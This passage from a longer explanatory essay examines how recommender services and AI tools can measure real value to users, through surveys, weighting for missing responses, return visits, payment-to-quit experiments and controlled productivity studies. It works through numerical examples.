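Surveys would still help with many videos that people sleep through. In the earlier example, video B averages 31.8 logged minutes, nearly all from sleepers, and video A averages 10. If 10% of answers about B and 80% of answers about A are favourable, multiplying logged minutes by those shares gives B 3.2 valued minutes and A 8. A now ranks first, as it should, even though no sleeper answered.

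The method fails when people who stay awake like the video. Suppose a 50-minute documentary and a 50-minute drama each play to the end 100,000 times. Everyone watches the drama, but 40,000 of the documentary's viewers sleep through it. The service shows its survey during each play, and 2% of the people who are awake answer.

| | Documentary | Drama |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers awake | 60,000 | 100,000 |
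| Answers | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Satisfied answers | 900 (75%) | 1,400 (70%) |
| Valued minutes per play, as estimated | 37.5 | 35 |
| Valued minutes per play, counting only people awake | 22.5 | 35 |

The service ranks the documentary first, although people spent far more time watching and enjoying the drama. More surveys would make the 75% figure more precise, but it still wouldn't apply to viewers who were asleep.

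Companies try to correct for missing answers. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) examined a large recommender at Google in which people answered about 2% of surveys. Response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher, so the raw answers overstated satisfaction. The researchers trained a model to predict each person's chance of answering and weighted each answer by one divided by that chance, a method called *inverse propensity weighting*.

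For example, take 10,000 keen users who answer 4% of the time and are satisfied 80% of the time, and 10,000 reluctant users who answer 1% of the time and are satisfied 40% of the time. The service gets 400 answers from the keen group and 100 from the reluctant one, and 72% of them are favourable. With weights of 25 and 100, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{320 \times 25 + 40 \times 100}{20{,}000} = 60\%,$$

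which is the true rate. In a live test, the Google researchers found that this correction reduced dissatisfying experiences, with larger improvements among people who rarely answered. Yu and colleagues use the same method at TikTok.

Weighting works if people who don't answer resemble people with similar records who do, but sleepers don't resemble them. The documentary's response rate is 1.2%, so each answer gets a weight of about 83, and the 900 favourable answers represent 75,000 satisfied viewers. But only 60,000 people were awake, and 45,000 of them were satisfied. The weighting has assigned sleepers the opinions of people who watched. No weight can fix this, because people who are asleep can't answer, which leaves no answers from them to weight.

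Christakopoulou and colleagues also limit how large the weights can get, so that a few answers don't dominate. This is reasonable, but it weakens the correction where answers are scarcest.

The service could make better use of the low response rate as a warning. If it knows that 2% of waking viewers answer, a rate of 1.2% suggests that about 40% of the documentary's viewers were not awake to respond. That estimate would be too high if people awake in bed are less willing to press a button, so the service would need to check it against cameras or idle prompts in a small group of homes.

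### What asking the next day would change

Someone who fell asleep during a video can answer a question about it the next day. Cunningham and colleagues say some platforms already ask about a person's last session at the start of the next one, and the Google survey asked about an item from the person's recent history. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues' theorem, such an answer is feedback given in one situation about another.

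Suppose the service waits until the next day to ask about the documentary, and 2% of all 100,000 viewers respond. Of these 2,000 answers, 800 come from people who slept through it. If the survey includes the option "I didn't watch this" and those 800 people choose it, the satisfied share is 900 out of 2,000, or 45%. That gives the correct figure of 22.5 valued minutes per play, and the drama moves into first place.

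Without that option, the sleepers have to rate something they didn't see. Some may remember liking the title, or assume they enjoyed whatever was on. The documentary would overtake the drama again if more than 62.5% of the sleepers gave a favourable answer. Adding the option could therefore matter more than collecting thousands of extra responses.

Delaying the survey also introduces errors. A survey at the start of the next session reaches only people who come back. If half of the people who fell asleep during the documentary stay away while everyone else returns, the survey's estimate rises from 22.5 to about 28 minutes. People also forget, and someone who played six episodes in one night may not know which ones they saw. A service could show a few stills from the episode and ask for the last scene the person remembers, which might also reveal roughly when they fell asleep.

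The answer may also depend on when the question is asked. Li and colleagues want to capture a person's immediate experience, so Kuaishou's question can appear once someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. An answer given then may accurately describe how the video began, but it comes too early to show whether the person stayed awake. A question asked at breakfast comes closer to measuring reflective endorsement, because the person can weigh the evening's viewing against being tired at work.

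A survey of people who use recordings to fall asleep needs to ask separately how much they heard and whether they were glad the recording was on. A listener like Newman could truthfully say "I didn't hear most of it" and "I'm glad it was on". Combining the two questions would either mark a podcast down for helping someone fall asleep or count hours of unheard audio as time well spent. Separate answers would distinguish this listener from someone whose television kept playing a series they had already stopped watching.

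### Careless and flattering answers

People may tap an answer just to make the question go away. Yu and colleagues list random answers as a problem they have not solved.

Researchers often try to catch such answers with *attention checks*, questions that anyone who is reading should get right. In the Twitter study, participants also saw two tweets that were clearly left-wing or right-wing, and the researchers discarded the whole survey if the answers about them were wrong. Of 2,026 completed surveys, 1,730 passed and 15% failed. The participants had already passed an attention test to join the recruitment site and were earning $10 for about half an hour's work. People answering an unpaid question in the middle of a video have less reason to be careful.

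The task was tiring, though. Milli and colleagues asked at least ten questions about each tweet, or roughly 180 in 30 minutes, which left about ten seconds per answer, including reading time. Pass rates varied from 79% to 93% across the study's four rounds, but the check tweets changed each time, so part of that variation may be due to how obvious they were. An attentive person who doesn't follow politics could fail such a check, and a careless one could pass by luck.

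Discarding surveys that fail an attention check can also distort the sample. People who skim a questionnaire may skim Twitter too, and their preferences may differ from those of careful readers. Removing them makes the remaining answers more reliable but less representative of distracted users, whom a platform most needs to understand. In an app, the check would also add a second question to a survey that fewer than 2% of people answer.

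Some answers are careful but still too favourable. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get anything other than a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out with a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", where four of the five options are positive. Participants also said that people often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Platforms therefore have some control over the result through their choice of wording. Several participants had tried different questions to find ones that agreed with their existing measures of quality, and an innocuous question can help justify a controversial decision to demote certain posts.

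People may also describe the person they would like to be. Someone who says they want fewer angry posts but keeps replying to them might have a real preference and fail to act on it, or might just be giving the respectable answer. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that stated values reflect real preferences. The researchers asked 715 US users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts.

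People's stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. The posts they liked and shared tended to match their stated values, while those they replied to mostly didn't. If the survey answers were meaningless, they should not have matched the accounts people chose to follow. However, people may also follow accounts and share posts to look good to others, and the data on individual engagement came from only 149 participants. The study audited existing feeds, so it doesn't show that ranking by stated values would leave people better off.

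Careless tapping is easier to measure than self-flattery, and a service can estimate it without discarding anyone. Suppose a survey has two buttons, and the service randomly swaps their positions. If a share $c$ of people always tap the left-hand button, and a share $s$ of everyone else is satisfied, the proportions of "satisfied" answers will be

$$c + (1-c)s \quad\text{and}\quad (1-c)s,$$

depending on which side that button is on. If the results are 78% and 72%, then $c$ is 6% and $s$ is about 77%. The service could calculate this separately for midday and midnight, to see whether the people who do answer late at night are still reading the question.

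## Later behaviour and experiments as evidence of value

A sleeping viewer can't answer a survey, but might search for the series by name the next evening or go back to the last scene they remember. Unattended play can't produce either action. Researchers have also studied return visits over several weeks, paid people to give up a service, and checked whether AI tools helped users finish their work. This evidence is scarcer and slower to collect than minutes played, and some of it measures habit or need more than value.

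### Searching, saving and returning

Three deliberate actions are fairly easy for a service to log:

| Action | What it observes | Closest meaning of value | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a title | The person remembered it and typed it | Momentary want | They may be following an advertisement or a friend's tip |
| Saving an item | The person wanted to be able to find it again | Reflective endorsement, weakly | Many saved items go unwatched |
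| Returning without a prompt | The person opened the service and chose the item again | Momentary want on a second occasion | They may be returning out of habit |

Where a viewer resumes can be as useful to know as whether they return. If the person whose series ran until three in the morning goes back to the twentieth minute of the first episode, that shows they want to continue and roughly when they stopped watching. If they press play on episode seven instead, it may be only because the player offered it.

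People also take later actions, such as saving, more often for some kinds of content than for others. They save recipes because they will need them again, but they rarely save a joke, however much they laughed. A service that ranked everything by saves would therefore favour recipes over comedy. Uploaders could make this worse by asking viewers to save every video.

Services prompt some return visits by sending notifications. According to *Thinking Fast & Slow for a Personalized Notification System*, thenote.app's summary of Netflix's work on notifications, the company sends hundreds of millions of messages a day. The summary also says that Netflix tries to balance short-term engagement against the long-term experience of members, who may opt out if they get too many messages. Someone who opens the app after a message is awake, but might not have come back without it. Services could record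 which visits follow a message and count them separately.

### Predicting return from one day's behaviour

Return visits take weeks to observe, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them. Companies therefore look for early behaviour that predicts return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a service for browsing and saving images, chose its predictors.

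The researchers started with people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. They trained a model to identify this 4% from what each person did on the day between the two periods. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, the model correctly picked the one who did 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

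Raw counts were misleading because people who see more images also click on more of them. The researchers divided each count by the number of images shown and compared the result with the same person's usual rate. After this correction, a higher rate of clicking and light browsing across many topics was associated with a lower chance of becoming a regular user, while saves and longer exploration of related images were still associated with a higher chance.

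Pinterest then rewarded its recommender for images that led to deliberate actions later in the session. If $r_i$ is the value of a save, download or screenshot $i$ steps after the recommended image, the reward is

$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that gives less credit to later actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a value of 1 for each save, saves at the second and fourth steps earn the original image $0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629$.

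Two other signals accompanied this reward: a penalty for images that people opened and abandoned almost at once, and extra weight for images that drew people into a new interest. Pinterest tested each on its home feed for three or four weeks. A "successful session" in the results is a visit with at least one action, such as saving an image, searching or opening an image.

| Addition to the recommender | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
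|---|---|---|
| Reward for later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for images abandoned at once | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Extra weight for new interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The reward for later actions also raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%, which is a small gain but direct evidence that more people came back.

The penalty failed when Pinterest first launched it. It applied to any image that people closed within a second without doing anything further. Overall results on the home feed improved, but a longer test showed that retention and engagement were falling among less frequent users. A cut-off of half a second worked better for them. With separate limits, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive in both groups. Pinterest would have missed the problem if it had run a shorter test or looked only at averages.

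### Whether total time brings the problem back

Pinterest counts a rise in total time spent as supporting evidence that its method improves engagement. This seems to bring back the measure it was trying to improve on, but the risk of counting inattentive time is smaller than on a video service because Pinterest shows mostly still images, which don't keep playing by themselves. The reward for deeper sessions also comes from saves, downloads and screenshots, so a person who falls asleep can't add to it.

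In their wider argument, which depends more on time, Wang and colleagues propose that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, longer sessions to faster return, and faster return to retention. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back a median of about 2.2 hours sooner than people with shorter sessions. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. Keen users probably have longer sessions and visit more often, in which case making a session longer would not bring anyone back sooner.

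A video service that copied this reasoning could make a larger mistake. Suppose someone opens the app at eight every evening. If they watch for ten minutes, the next visit begins 23 hours and 50 minutes after the session ends. If they fall asleep and playback continues until three in the morning, the gap is 17 hours. By this measure, the person seems to have returned almost seven hours sooner, although they opened the app at the same time.

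Even an accurate measure of whether people return to a service doesn't show why they do. They may consider the time well spent, or they may open the service whenever they are bored. Subscription renewals are weaker evidence of value, since many people keep paying for services they have stopped using. Pinterest's researchers call a long run of related images a "rabbit hole", a term that could cover an afternoon someone enjoyed planning a kitchen or an hour of browsing they regretted.

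### When more engagement means less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who consume more than they want to. It compares them to a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants another bowl, when the guest would rather the host took the crisps away.

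The model divides each person into an impulsive self, which wants the next item, and a considered self, which takes account of the whole session and of what else the person could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. Their measure of welfare is therefore reflective endorsement. Four quantities describe what happens:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
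- $W$ is the value of spending that time on something else.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the person continues without thinking. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the considered self is still interested. This phase lasts an average of $1/(1-q)$ items, each with a net value of $v-W$. In the second, the considered self has had enough but the person keeps going on impulse. This phase lasts an average of $p/(1-p)$ items, and each one costs the person $W$. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected net value, $S$, are therefore

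$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the considered self keeps the person away altogether.

The table shows four kinds of content, with $W = 1$. The numbers are invented.

| Content | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds considered interest longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
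| More moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three changes double the length of a session, but one doubles its value and the other two halve it. A service that measures only session length can't distinguish between them.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for people than the best available content in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds their interest for longer but offers less value per item. If it is no more moreish, its sessions can be longer only because $q$ is higher. A higher $q$ gives people more items that they want, so the session can be worth less only if each item is worth less. The padded content, such as a long series of lessons where one short video would have been enough, is an example of this second case, which can occur even when nobody acts on impulse.

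If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value per item, the most engaging content is close to the best choice for users. If making the original content more moreish also makes it more enjoyable, so that $v = 3 + 0.8p$, engagement and net value rise together until $p$ reaches 0.5. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but their net value falls.

Return visits can help show which side of that point a service is on. If the original content becomes steadily more moreish and nothing else changes, sessions grow to 15 items, when their net value is zero, and any further increase makes people quit. In a real audience, people would leave at different times because some have better things to do. Suppose $W$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 3 across the audience. When $p$ is 0, everyone visits and consumes five items. When $p$ is 0.9, only people with a $W$ below about 1.07 still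 visit, which is 23% of the audience, but they consume 14 items each. A company that studied only these remaining visitors would think the change had succeeded, because the average session has almost tripled, but total consumption has fallen by more than a third.

Autoplay fits this model because it raises $p$ by giving the considered self fewer chances to stop. Sleep fits less well. People stay away from moreish content because it takes time they could have used, but someone who is asleep loses little when a documentary keeps playing, and so has no reason to avoid the service afterwards. A fall in visits could therefore reveal videos that keep people up too late, but not videos that only gain watch time while viewers sleep.

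### Inferring considered preferences from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) tried to turn this idea into a way of ranking content. They assume that impulse and considered value both bring people back, but over different periods. A funny clip might make someone reopen the app within the hour, whereas a useful skiing lesson might bring them back all week.

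They describe visits with a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[a_{t'}\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + b_{t'}\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the person's base rate, and the sum adds the effects of all earlier visits. A visit at time $t'$ triggers, on average, $a_{t'}$ further visits through impulse and $b_{t'}$ through considered value. These two effects fade at the rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ respectively, and the central assumption is that $\beta_1$ is larger.

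In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 4 and $\beta_2$ to 1. If time is in days and $a$ and $b$ are equal, the impulsive effect starts four times as strong as the considered one. After one day it is a fifth as strong as the considered effect, and after two days about a hundredth. A service can therefore use the timing of many visits to learn which kinds of content have lasting effects, and rank by those effects alone.

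Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data would separate the two effects, provided that their assumptions hold. Some of these are demanding:

- Impulsive effects must fade at a different rate from considered ones. When the researchers made the rates equal in a simulation, the estimates of what the person wanted became very inaccurate.
- What the service shows can't depend on when the person visited before. YouTube's PLUM model would break this rule, because its training data include the hours since the last viewing.
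- The model leaves out long-term addiction. If a compulsion kept someone coming back for months, the method would read it as considered value.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Agarwal and colleagues estimate preferences separately for each person, and one simulation used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each. Someone who opened an app three times a day would need more than 900 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling the records of similar people, which would help but also hide differences between them.

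The tests used only simulated users who followed the model's own rules. Ranking by the estimated considered preference achieved the highest possible value, while ranking by engagement achieved little more than half of that, even when impulse and value were only slightly opposed. This shows that the calculation works when people behave as the model assumes, but it is not evidence that real people behave that way.

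The method partly solves the problem of unattended play, because a return visit counts once, however long the previous session lasted. But the model summarises each session by averaging its items, so if the sleeper comes back the next evening, all six episodes share the credit equally, including the five that nobody saw. Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with stronger engagement. If engagement were measured in minutes played, the unseen episodes would get more credit than the first twenty minutes, even though those minutes may be why the person returned.

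### Paying people to give up a service

Economists can measure the value of a whole service by offering people money to do without it. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, participants got the money only if they gave up the service for a set period. Someone might choose between keeping Facebook and taking $50 to go without it for a month. Participants who exaggerated how much they valued the service risked turning down money they would rather have had. The median user needed about $48 to give up Facebook for a month.

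In *How much is social media worth?*, Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018) held auctions in which people bid for a payment to deactivate their Facebook accounts. The winners had to keep them deactivated for up to a year. In all three experiments, the average user would have needed more than $1,000 for a full year.

Twelve months at $48 comes to only $576, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. One is a median and the other an average, which a few very high bids can raise. If five people want $100, $300, $600, $1,000 and $4,000, the median is $600 and the average is $1,200. A year without Facebook may also be more than twelve times as hard as a month, because a person can put off messages and invitations for a few weeks but not for a year. In an earlier working paper, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni say their choice experiments show convergent validity, meaning that different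 ways of measuring the same thing give consistent answers.

These amounts are more doubtful as a measure of benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. A person might demand $48 to stop using Facebook because it improves their life, because breaking a habit is unpleasant, or because all their friends are there. The amount therefore reflects what people want when they stop to consider it. That is closer to endorsement than minutes of use are, but people can be wrong about what is good for them.

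Researchers can separate the value of a service from the harm of being left out by also asking what people would pay, or need to be paid, if everyone they knew left too. Suppose a student would need $50 to stop using an app for a month, but would pay $20 to have the whole class, themselves included, stop together. The $50 alone makes the app look valuable, but the $20 shows that the student would be better off if the whole class went without it, and that much of the $50 was compensation for missing out. This design is harder to run because the question has real consequences only if researchers can persuade a whole group to leave. The answer also depends on who counts as "everyone", since a student may care whether classmates leave but not whether strangers do.

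Offering people money to give something up can show how much they value it even when they aren't paying attention to it, which most other signals can't do. A listener who falls asleep to a podcast every night may hear only ten minutes of each episode, but could still demand a good price to give it up. The listener only has to pay attention to the offer. However, a price for a whole service can't rank the videos on it. Pricing one feature would be more practical. For example, offering people money to leave autoplay off for a month would show how much they minded doing without it.

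### Whether an AI tool got the job done

For AI tools, researchers can often check the result of the work instead of the user's opinion of it, and the two can differ greatly. They can run a program's tests whether or not anyone has read the code, and check an airline's records to see whether a chatbot booked the ticket. Checking results comes closest to measuring benefit, at least when the test covers what the user needed.

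METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this gap in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. According to a passage of METR's paper quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, when it had increased that time by 19%. A developer who relied on their answers would have wrongly concluded that the tool saved them time.

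That result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up that METR began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among programmers who had also taken part in the first study, and 4% less among new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. As with satisfaction surveys, the people missing from the data differed from those in it. The people and tasks that AI helped most were often left out, so both estimates probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours".

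Programmers were poor judges of how much AI would help, but they had some idea of where it would. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

Self-reports remain much higher than these measurements. When METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work, the median answer was that they worked three times as fast. Their estimates of the increase in value were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier mistake. The survey and the experiments cover different people and models, so the difference between their results does not show how much people exaggerate.

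Giving everyone the same job avoids relying on opinions or a selective choice of tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR measured the program's running time, so approving every suggestion unread would help a participant only if the program became faster. The pilot covered one task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

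Success on a task may not reach the people it is meant to benefit. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 companies and found that AI tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes the same pattern. A count of completed coding tasks would include work still waiting for review.

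A correct answer can also leave the user worse off later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People with an AI assistant did better while they had it, but those who lost access after only about ten minutes did worse than people who had never had it, and gave up more often. That loss matters to a student preparing for an exam, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a tax form filled in.

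The experiments were too short to test whether this effect builds up over months of use. If it does, return visits would also be weaker evidence of benefit. People who had become less able to work alone would have more reason to come back, and a developer could mistake their dependence for satisfaction.
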